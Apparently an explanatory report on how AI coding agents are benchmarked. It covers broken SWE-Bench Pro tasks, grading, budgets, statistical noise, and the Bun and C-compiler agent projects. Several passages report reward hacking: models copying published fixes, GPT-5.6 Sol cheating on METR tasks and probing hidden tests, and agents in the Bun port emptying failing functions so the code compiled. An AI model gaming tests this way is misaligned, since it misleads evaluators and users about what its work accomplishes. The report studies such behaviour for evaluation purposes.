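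The two reviews differed most on weak tests. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the problem the engineers named most often, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Weak tests are harder to find because they produce passes, which attract less suspicion than failures. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so there may be more weak tests among them.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from version histories.

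If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, good guesses, memorised fixes and copied fixes could all explain such passes, and they make small differences on SWE-Bench Pro hard to trust, including Fugu-Ultra's 4.5-point lead over Opus 4.8.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and discarded 89, leaving 642 in version 2. Scale AI publishes the benchmark.

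| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests are too weak or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

480 tasks (66%) needed to be repaired or removed, about twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks. But 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, for example to run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. The grading for many of those tasks may already have been correct.

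The project employed 23 engineers for 404 hours. They could add a missing requirement to the instructions, but they could not reveal how the reference solution worked or change a test to match the instructions. In a task for the security scanner Vuls, the instructions were to use an application's folder name if its real name was unreadable. Systems reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept an edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

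Dan and colleagues also made the benchmark harder to cheat on. They removed later version history and allowed network connections only to the model's provider. Their grader applies each patch in a fresh container before running the tests. The old grader used the container where the system had worked, and some trials passed only because of changes outside the patch.

The hardening also corrected some unfair failures. The old grader could not install the hidden tests when a system had rightly edited a file that those tests also change. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed a total of 44 trials for this reason, and the new grader has no such failures.

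Repairing the instructions for 27 tasks raised scores. Every system had failed 18 of these tasks before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Blocking web access lowered scores. One frontier model had copied the published fix in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it could solve only 237 of those without access to GitHub.

On version 2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. The rise from 80.3% to 99.4% does not measure the effect of the repairs, because the two figures come from different evaluations. Discarding 89 tasks could have raised 80.3% to at most 91.4%, and only if the system had failed all of them. The rest of the rise could come from the repairs, newer models or different settings. Memorization may also contribute, since the fixes were public before the companies trained these models.

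Version 2 can no longer rank the strongest systems, but its 51 hardest tasks still distinguish them from weaker ones. Astra scored 90.2% on these tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash 58.8%, although they are only 2 points apart on the full set.

### Code that works but that maintainers would reject

Better tests would still not show whether a project would accept the code. In METR's study of merge decisions, four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without being told who or what had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

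Maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' unreliability. The adjustment divides each merge rate by 68%, the rate for human-written patches, so 34% becomes 50%. On average, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally unreliable when judging AI-written and human-written patches. But they might have recognised the human-written patches, which were already in their projects. If that raised the 68%, the 24-point gap is too large.

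Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not really fix the problem. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when tests graded the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR is confident that the difference is large, but less confident in the exact values, because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

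METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems, so part of the gap may reflect how the models were prompted rather than what they can do. All five models are now at least a year old. The same pattern appears outside SWE-bench, though. METR notes on its time horizons page that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

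*Senior SWE-Bench*, from the company Snorkel AI, reports both kinds of result for current models. The basic solve rate counts patches that pass tests of behaviour. The tasteful solve rate also depends on whether the code avoids bloat and follows the repository's practices. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic rate of 62.1% and a tasteful rate of 34.7% for Opus 5. If every tasteful solution also counts as a basic one, about 44% of Opus 5's working patches failed on quality.

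The two rates also show different amounts of improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, though the models ran at different effort settings. Opus 5's basic rate is 40% higher, which implies a rise of about 18 points, while its tasteful rate is only 4.2 points higher.

Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all had a tasteful rate of 34.7%, or 33 of 95 tasks. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 by at least one. Taking one attempt from each model and always picking a successful one where it existed could therefore have scored 58%, although three attempts by one model would also have solved more than 33 tasks.

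Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the quality of the code, and the benchmark averages their scores. Ehrenberg found that the pair gave more consistent scores than a single judge, and expects using two judges to reduce bias toward models from a judge's own family. But if each judge favours its own family, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would still have an advantage over models from other companies, such as Google.

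FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, combines several graders to decide whether a patch is good enough to merge. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the original tasks and rubrics and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet, and the others earn partial credit:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any blocker fails} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i v_i x_i}{\sum_i v_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

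Here $x_i$ is the result on criterion $i$ and $v_i$ is its weight. Ordinary tests check the behaviour. Software checks that the patch is not too large and stays within the permitted files. The tests that the system writes must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. A model judges style and design.

To avoid failures like the one in pylint, another model can adapt the hidden tests to the names and wording that the system chose. But that model might change a test so much that it no longer detects a real fault. To check for both kinds of mistake, Cognition has each task's author write a wrong solution that might pass and an unusual correct one that might fail.

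Lu and colleagues claim an 81% reduction in grading errors. In one place they describe this as accepting fewer wrong solutions than SWE-Bench Pro does, and in another as making fewer errors of all kinds than other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines.

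| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 7.6 to 21.6 points, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Stricter grading may partly explain this, but Cognition changed the tasks at the same time. A score of 45.5% doesn't mean that 45.5% of the patches were good enough to merge. If accepted patches earned 90% of the available credit on average, about 51% of patches would have been accepted.

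### How cheating changed one model's time horizon

Reward hacking lets a system pass a task by exploiting weaknesses in the grader. METR (2026) defines cheating on its tasks as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the trials in which the model cheated.

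| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The estimates vary so much because only a few long tasks determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. If cheating on those tasks counts as success, few failures remain among them, and the crossing point moves far beyond the lengths that the tasks cover. Leaving out the trials with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks.

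METR normally counts cheating as failure. This fits best with reading a score as a lower bound, because the system gets no credit for work it didn't do. The score may understate the system's capability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. But if METR missed some of the cheating, even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

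METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how much a model cheats. Two models' scores could therefore differ partly because one model received clearer instructions about the rules.

Other benchmarks handle cheating differently. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, a run that consults a source containing the solution scores zero. *Senior SWE-Bench* excludes trials with reward hacking and, by default, drops any task on which all of a top model's trials were excluded. This removed 12 of 100 tasks with one trial per model and 5 with three. If models cheat mainly on tasks that are hard for them, these exclusions make the remaining set easier.

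### Why combined systems need better graders

A system that makes many attempts and selects one has more chances to benefit from a grader's mistakes than a model that makes one attempt. This claim is based on reasoning, not an experiment. Suppose a system can't solve a task, but each of its wrong patches has an independent 5% chance of passing the hidden tests. If it makes ten attempts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would pass.

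The system benefits only if it can pick the patch that would pass. If it chooses at random, its chance stays at 5%. It does better if its selector resembles the grader, for example by writing tests much like the hidden ones, or if it can learn about the grader during the trial. On some of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. A system with many agents could make more such submissions, and evaluators would have more records to check.

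Grading can favor a reviewer model that overlooks the same faults as the grader. Suppose a system writes 100 patches, of which 80 are correct, and the grader wrongly accepts 4 of the other 20. The recorded score is 84. A reviewer is then added that finds half of the faulty patches, and the system repairs them, so 90 are correct. If the reviewer is equally good at finding every kind of fault, it catches 2 of the 4 that the grader misses, and the recorded score is 92. If it catches none of those 4, the score is 94. Both reviewers improve the code by the same amount, but a developer who went by the score would choose the one that misses the same faults as the grader.

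The risk is greatest when the same model both selects a system's patches and grades them. *Senior SWE-Bench* uses Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges, so a system that used them to choose among its patches would favor patches that those models score highly. Its tasteful solve rate could rise even if human maintainers saw no improvement.

Combining models could also make a score more accurate. A reviewer model from another family might reject a patch that exploits the grader, or catch faults that the tests miss. An experiment could compare these effects by grading the selected patches twice, once with the benchmark's usual grader and once with maintainers whose judgments the system could not anticipate. If selection exploits the usual grader, the gap between the two scores should widen as the number of attempts increases.

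## Budgets, repeated runs and statistical error

A pass rate means little unless the budget $b$ is reported with it, even if the grader is perfect. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, raised its token budget from 1 million to 10 million, performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25%. On Terminal-Bench, scores kept rising beyond ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report. A score measured under a tight budget is a lower bound on frontier capability, and may be far below it. Chance can also push scores above the true value as easily as below it.

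### What a trial costs

Providers charge by the token, and they charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, give a formula for the cost of one model call. Summed over all calls $j$ in a trial, it becomes

$$\text{cost} = \sum_j \big[(I_j - R_j - W_j)\,p_I + R_j\,p_R + W_j\,p_W + O_j\,p_O\big]$$

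Here $I$ is all the input, $R$ the part read from the cache, $W$ the part written to it, and $O$ the output. Each $p$ is a list price per token. The sum has to include every call by a router, critic or worker agent, and every discarded attempt, each at the price of the model that made it.

Because each call resends the conversation, most of the input is usually cached. Suppose a trial has 50 calls, the first reads 5,000 tokens, and each later call reads 1,000 more than the one before. The input adds up to 1,475,000 tokens, of which only 54,000 are new. Liu and Han report that cached input costs 28.7% of the full input price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ignoring the discount would overstate the trial's input cost about threefold for GLM-5.3-Flash and fifteenfold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

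Public leaderboards contain some large cost errors. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs of 333 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton University hosts. The median published cost was right, but one run listed at $489 had cost about $42, probably because the software had counted cached tokens twice. Sixteen other runs used prices from before OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%. According to the leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the listed costs ignore caching discounts.

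### Cost per solved task and the frontier

Cost per solved task is the total bill, including failed trials, divided by the number of tasks solved. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the research organisation imec, shows how easy it is to get this figure wrong. imec ran three harnesses on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro using rented graphics processors, so the bill depended on wall-clock time, the time from the start of a run to its end. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved 33 tasks in 1.26 hours for about $23, and Claude Code solved 32 in 2.48 hours for $45.

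imec reports that the cost of a solved task doubles from $0.35 to $0.70. Those figures match the bills divided by all 64 tasks. Divided by the tasks solved, they come to $0.69 and $1.41. The ratio is still about two, but a reader who compared imec's figures with a true cost per solved task would think both systems were half as expensive as they are. imec also corrected its results for the Pi harness to leave out runs in which agents repeated themselves until a four-hour limit stopped them. A user would have to pay for those hours.

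A system can cost more per solved task and still be the better choice. Suppose one system solves 50 of 100 tasks for $10 and another solves 60 for $30. The first costs 20 cents per solved task and the second costs 50 cents. The ten extra tasks cost $2 each, so the second system is better for a developer who values a solved task at $5.

Plotting score against cost avoids this problem. A configuration is on the frontier if no cheaper one scores as high. Among the configurations tested, the frontier shows the best score at each budget, $F(B)$. A system that makes several attempts internally should be plotted at its full cost. *DeltaSelect* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that repeated sampling can otherwise be mistaken for a better design.

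Expensive configurations often score lower than cheaper ones. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) compares nine configurations over 1,755 trials and finds no statistically significant correlation between token cost and score (r = −0.20, p = 0.60). The most expensive configuration, Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, had the lowest score. In *BeyondSWE*, many long trials used their extra tokens on repeated exploration or failed repairs.

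These results are compatible with AISI's because they compare different systems at whatever each one spent, whereas AISI varied the budget. Trials also tend to cost more when a task is going badly. In Srinivasan and Menzies's data, an attempt at one of the 20 hardest tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for a task of medium difficulty. Spending and success could therefore appear unrelated even if a higher limit helped every system. The same pattern makes cost estimates from a subset of tasks unreliable. Estimating from the medium tasks alone understated the cost of the full set by 20%.

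### When a limit decides the result

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a token cap. A small open-weight model attempted 136 short Python repairs four times each, with and without a cap of 1,532 tokens. The cap lowered the pass rate from 73.5% to 53.5%, but it also cut the tokens used per solved task about twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179, so which system ranks higher depends on the measure. A quarter of the uncapped trials ran to a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, so most of the saving probably came from stopping trials that were failing anyway.

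Telling the model about the cap helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence of the same length. The pass rate was 53.5% with a silent cap, 57.9% with the announcement and 60.7% with the unrelated sentence. Without that control, Nabi and colleagues could have credited the announcement with an improvement that came from adding any sentence. The result may not hold for large models on long tasks, where the model has more opportunity to plan how to use its budget.

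A token cap can also separate systems that are otherwise tied. Liu and Han applied one to finished trials of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their 445 easier tasks, counting a trial as failed if the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens.

| Limit on output tokens | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| About 7,900 | 53.5% | 49.2% | 33.7% |

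The order of the capped scores matches how much the model typically writes in each harness. Nobody reran the trials under a real cap, which might have made some finish sooner. A budget in money would probably have given a different result, since the average cost per trial differed by only 3% between the harnesses. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. Keeping an old cap can therefore make progress between models look smaller than it is.

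The effects of time limits are less predictable. In Arjmandi's comparison of harnesses, the rule for scoring timeouts changed one result by about 7 points. In Liu and Han's trials with Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode had 96 minutes per trial, and 12 trials over two runs reached that limit. With a ten-hour limit, no trials timed out, but passes rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89. Evaluators can't tell how much a limit matters by counting the trials it stopped, so they have to rerun some of those trials with more time.

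### Anthropic's test of memory and processor limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard when it enforced those amounts strictly. Its servers killed any container that exceeded its allowance, even for a brief spike in memory use, while the leaderboard used a more lenient provider.

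Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model and harness. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of trials under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The score was 6 points higher without a limit than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended level did not change the score significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 percentage points, while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would be left over, which Anthropic attributes to approaches that only work with generous resources.

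Memory limits can affect which model appears more capable. One task, for example, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a large set of data science packages, and under strict limits the installation runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs little memory.

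The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory, across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. The direction was the same for several Claude models, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. It recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the container stops. It also recommends that readers distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the systems ran under the same documented conditions.

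### How much a score changes between runs

Scores vary between runs even when the setup stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

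Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. The exact arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. Small differences can change which token the model chooses, and that token affects all the later ones. In two such runs on a Django task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and eventually put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

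The size of this variation follows from how often outcomes flip between two runs. A task that a system solves with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number of passes, and its outcome differs between two runs with probability $2p(1-p)$. If a share $f$ of $n$ tasks flips, the standard deviation of the pass rate between runs is therefore

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}$$

With Liu and Han's typical flip rate of 13%, $\sigma$ is 3.8 points for 45 tasks, 2.7 for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.1 for 500 tasks. Runs can differ by more than this. On the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, two runs of one Claude Opus 4.1 configuration scored 54% and 68% on the same 50 tasks.

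More runs reduce the error from random variation between runs, but the score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, and reducing that error requires more tasks. A system could score 70% on one set of 500 tasks in every run and 66% on another 500 of the same kind.

### What a comparison can detect

Giving two systems the same tasks removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks, because an easy set helps both. Suppose two systems solve 72% and 70% of 500 tasks. If each had its own set of 500, the 2-point difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points. If they attempt the same tasks and disagree on 13% of them, the standard error is 1.6 points. With separate sets, an evaluator would need about three times as many tasks per system for the same precision.

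A paired test uses only the tasks on which the two systems disagree. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. In a two-sided test, the p-value is 6.25% if there are five disagreements and all favour the same system, and 3.1% if there are six. The smallest difference that can be significant at the usual 5% threshold is therefore six tasks, which is 13.3 percentage points on a 45-task benchmark and 1.2 points on a 500-task benchmark.

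In Liu and Han's study, two runs on the 45 hard tasks usually disagreed on about six. They calculated that a true difference of 13 points between harnesses, about the largest possible at that rate of disagreement, would be statistically significant only about half the time, so no difference would be detected four times in five. With 445 tasks, a single run of each harness is enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

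Comparisons of cost have the same problem. Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 runs from the Princeton leaderboard on 48 shared tasks. The best run cost $171, and another cost $34 and scored 14.6 points lower. The difference in score was not statistically significant, so a buyer can't tell whether paying five times as much gets a better system. Across seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 steps from one frontier configuration to the next more expensive one showed no significant difference. These results don't show that the systems perform equally well, because on the 48 tasks the data could rule out a difference of more than 10 points for only 4.8% of the pairs.

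More runs help when the question concerns a fixed set of tasks. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ points four times in five at the 5% threshold, each system needs about

$$R = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma = 1.5$ this gives 9 runs each for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point, which are also the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues report. Few published comparisons include that many.

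### Choosing the best of many configurations

Measuring frontier capability means searching for a maximum, and a search tends to select lucky scores. Suppose ten configurations all have a true pass rate of 60% and a rerun standard deviation of 1.5 points. An evaluator runs each once and reports the highest score. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will be about $1.54 \times 1.5 = 2.3$ points too high. The error grows with the number of configurations:

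| Equally good configurations | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

With 45 tasks and a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the score of the best of ten configurations would be overstated by almost 6 points. The error is smaller when the configurations really differ, because a system that is far ahead will usually win without luck. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that selects machine-learning models automatically, explains that only luck specific to one candidate contributes to this error. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which candidate wins.

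Because of this selection bias, an honest score is not necessarily a lower bound on the frontier. Evaluators can avoid the bias by choosing a configuration on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. The second set has to stay out of the search, since trying all ten configurations on it and reporting the best score would reintroduce the bias. Rerunning the winner on the original tasks would remove the luck of individual trials, but not the advantage of a configuration that happens to suit those tasks. GitHub's figures for HydraFusion could contain both errors, because they come from the same benchmarks GitHub used for tuning.

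Experiments show the same bias. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that when researchers tune a system on a benchmark, the winning version's score from that tuning is consistently too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly change themselves and keep the changes that score best. Measuring the gains on a small separate test set removed the bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gains from 15.5 to 5.7 points. However, holding tasks back makes scores noisier, and splitting 500 tasks in half raises the rerun standard deviation on each half by about 40%.

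Successive halving can make the search cheaper. It gives every candidate a small equal budget, drops the worse half, and gives the rest more. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with the recorded trials of their 34 runs, for which a complete evaluation cost $5,400. Spending $354 was enough, 80% of the time, to pick an affordable run that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one. That target is lenient because 48 tasks are too few to distinguish runs with similar scores. With a quarter of the full budget, the method found the exact best run only 60.5% of the time, though its choices averaged just 1.4 points below the best. The simulation assumed that the evaluator knew each trial's cost in advance.

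### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Repeated trials also show how dependable a system is. The usual measure of potential is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ trials. Its counterpart, written pass^k, is the share solved in all $k$. If a system solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the two measures average these quantities over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k:\ 1-(1-p_i)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k:\ p_i^k$$

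If system A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, and system B has a 60% chance of solving each task, both have a pass@1 of 60%. Over five trials per task, A solves 60 tasks at least once and the same 60 every time. B solves about 99 at least once and about 8 every time.

Evaluators can estimate both measures more accurately by running more than $k$ trials and averaging over every group of $k$. If a system solves a task in 3 of 10 trials, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so its estimated pass@5 on that task is 92%.

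Actual systems fall between A and B. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview, an open-weight coding model, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. On *SWE Atlas*, scores were typically two to three times as high for at least one success in three trials as for three successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) goes further, with 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks, which are not programming but use current models:

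| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 of the models tested, but Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 trials (pass^20) on 47.5% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by pass@1 and second by pass^20.

Pass@k is the more suitable measure of frontier potential, provided that a selector can find the successful attempt. The cost plot should show the result at the total cost of all $k$ trials. Pass@k describes only the present system and, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training.

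Pass^k is the better guide when a system must be dependable, especially when it repeats the same kind of job without supervision, such as updating a project's dependencies every night. If a team instead plans to attempt each of 100 different bugs once and review the results, pass@1 gives the number of repairs it can expect, which is about 60 with either System A or System B. The team could learn which kinds of bug to keep for its own developers if it used A, whereas a second attempt would be worth paying for if it used B.

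## Evidence from real projects

In a benchmark trial, people finish all their work before the model starts. In a real project, a skilled developer picks a model for each job, prepares tests and documentation that agents can use, watches what the agents do, and changes the instructions when something goes wrong. The function $S$ has no argument for this person, so a benchmark score can overstate or understate how well a system performs in real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the organisation's standard for employees. Yet developers with slightly older models have finished projects that they think would have taken a team a year.

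Large demonstrations, in which a developer takes on one very ambitious project, show that something is possible. To measure how much difference AI usually makes, researchers use records of ordinary work and experiments on it.

### A C compiler from sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, who works at Anthropic, describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

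The harness was very simple. Each agent worked in its own container, and when it finished a job, a new session started and picked the next one. There was no lead agent, and agents claimed jobs by writing a small file to a shared folder.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback agents received from them. He kept test output to a few lines because long output fills the context window. He added a fast option that runs 1% or 10% of the tests, since the model would otherwise spend hours running them. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks on every change.

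The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel with their new compiler. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by writing a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a mature free compiler, and a random remainder with the new one. If the kernel failed, the agent could hand more files back to GCC until it had isolated the fault. This let agents work on different bugs at the same time, but the method requires a finished program that does the same job, which few new projects have.

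The compiler still calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because the code it generates for that stage came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker had bugs. Its machine code is less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because changes often broke something else.

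The agents had no internet access, but the model had probably seen the source code of several C compilers in training, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the agents would build equally large programs of an unfamiliar kind.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project. In May 2026, Sumner translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

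Sumner first talked with the model for about three hours, and the model turned the discussion into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, and he read through the results. He tested the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

The translation of Bun to Rust used about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that hand out work to agents. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took two days. None of it worked, and most of the remaining time went into fixing compiler errors and failing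 tests.

Sumner monitored the workflows on most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he usually changed the workflow and left the code to the agents. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began running version-control commands that interfered with each other's work, so he banned those commands. When he later asked for code that compiles, agents emptied the functions that had errors. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. A benchmark trial allows no such corrections, so a system that emptied its functions would have failed.

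Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without modification. The Linux suite has over 60,000 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks. All tests passed on every platform before Sumner merged the port, and he reports that none were skipped or deleted.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a Zig check also added a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh a web page during development. Rust removes such checks from release builds, so page refreshing broke for some projects, although it worked in debug builds. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the shipped copy of Claude Code, which independently confirms that the port is in wide use.

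### What one success leaves open

| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | two weeks | 11 days |
| Price of the tokens | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |
| Human work | tests, harness, feedback | planning, monitoring, changes to the workflows |
| Source of correct behaviour | public test suites and GCC | the old code and its test suite |
| Known defects | missing and inefficient parts | 19 new bugs, since fixed |

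The prices leave out the two men's time, and neither man says how many hours he worked in total. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port. He adds that his team would never have done that, so the port did not save Bun three years of salary.

One success in one attempt is very weak evidence about the success rate. At the usual 5% threshold, it is compatible with any rate from 5% to 100%. Selective publication weakens the evidence further. If ten developers each try a project with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and the other attempts will probably never appear in a blog post. Carlini does report some failures. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large project.

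Both projects give a lower bound on what an expert can get from AI at these prices. They don't show that a team of agents was the best way to spend the money, because neither author tried a single agent with the same tests and budget. Both relied on Anthropic's models, so they give no evidence about mixing models from different companies. Both also had an unusually good way to check the result, whereas a developer designing a new product wouldn't have a million checks to run.

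### How long would each change have taken without AI?

Merged changes record how much work people finish, and they also supply tasks for benchmarks like Snowflake's. Epoch AI used merged changes to look for signs that AI was speeding up the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex.

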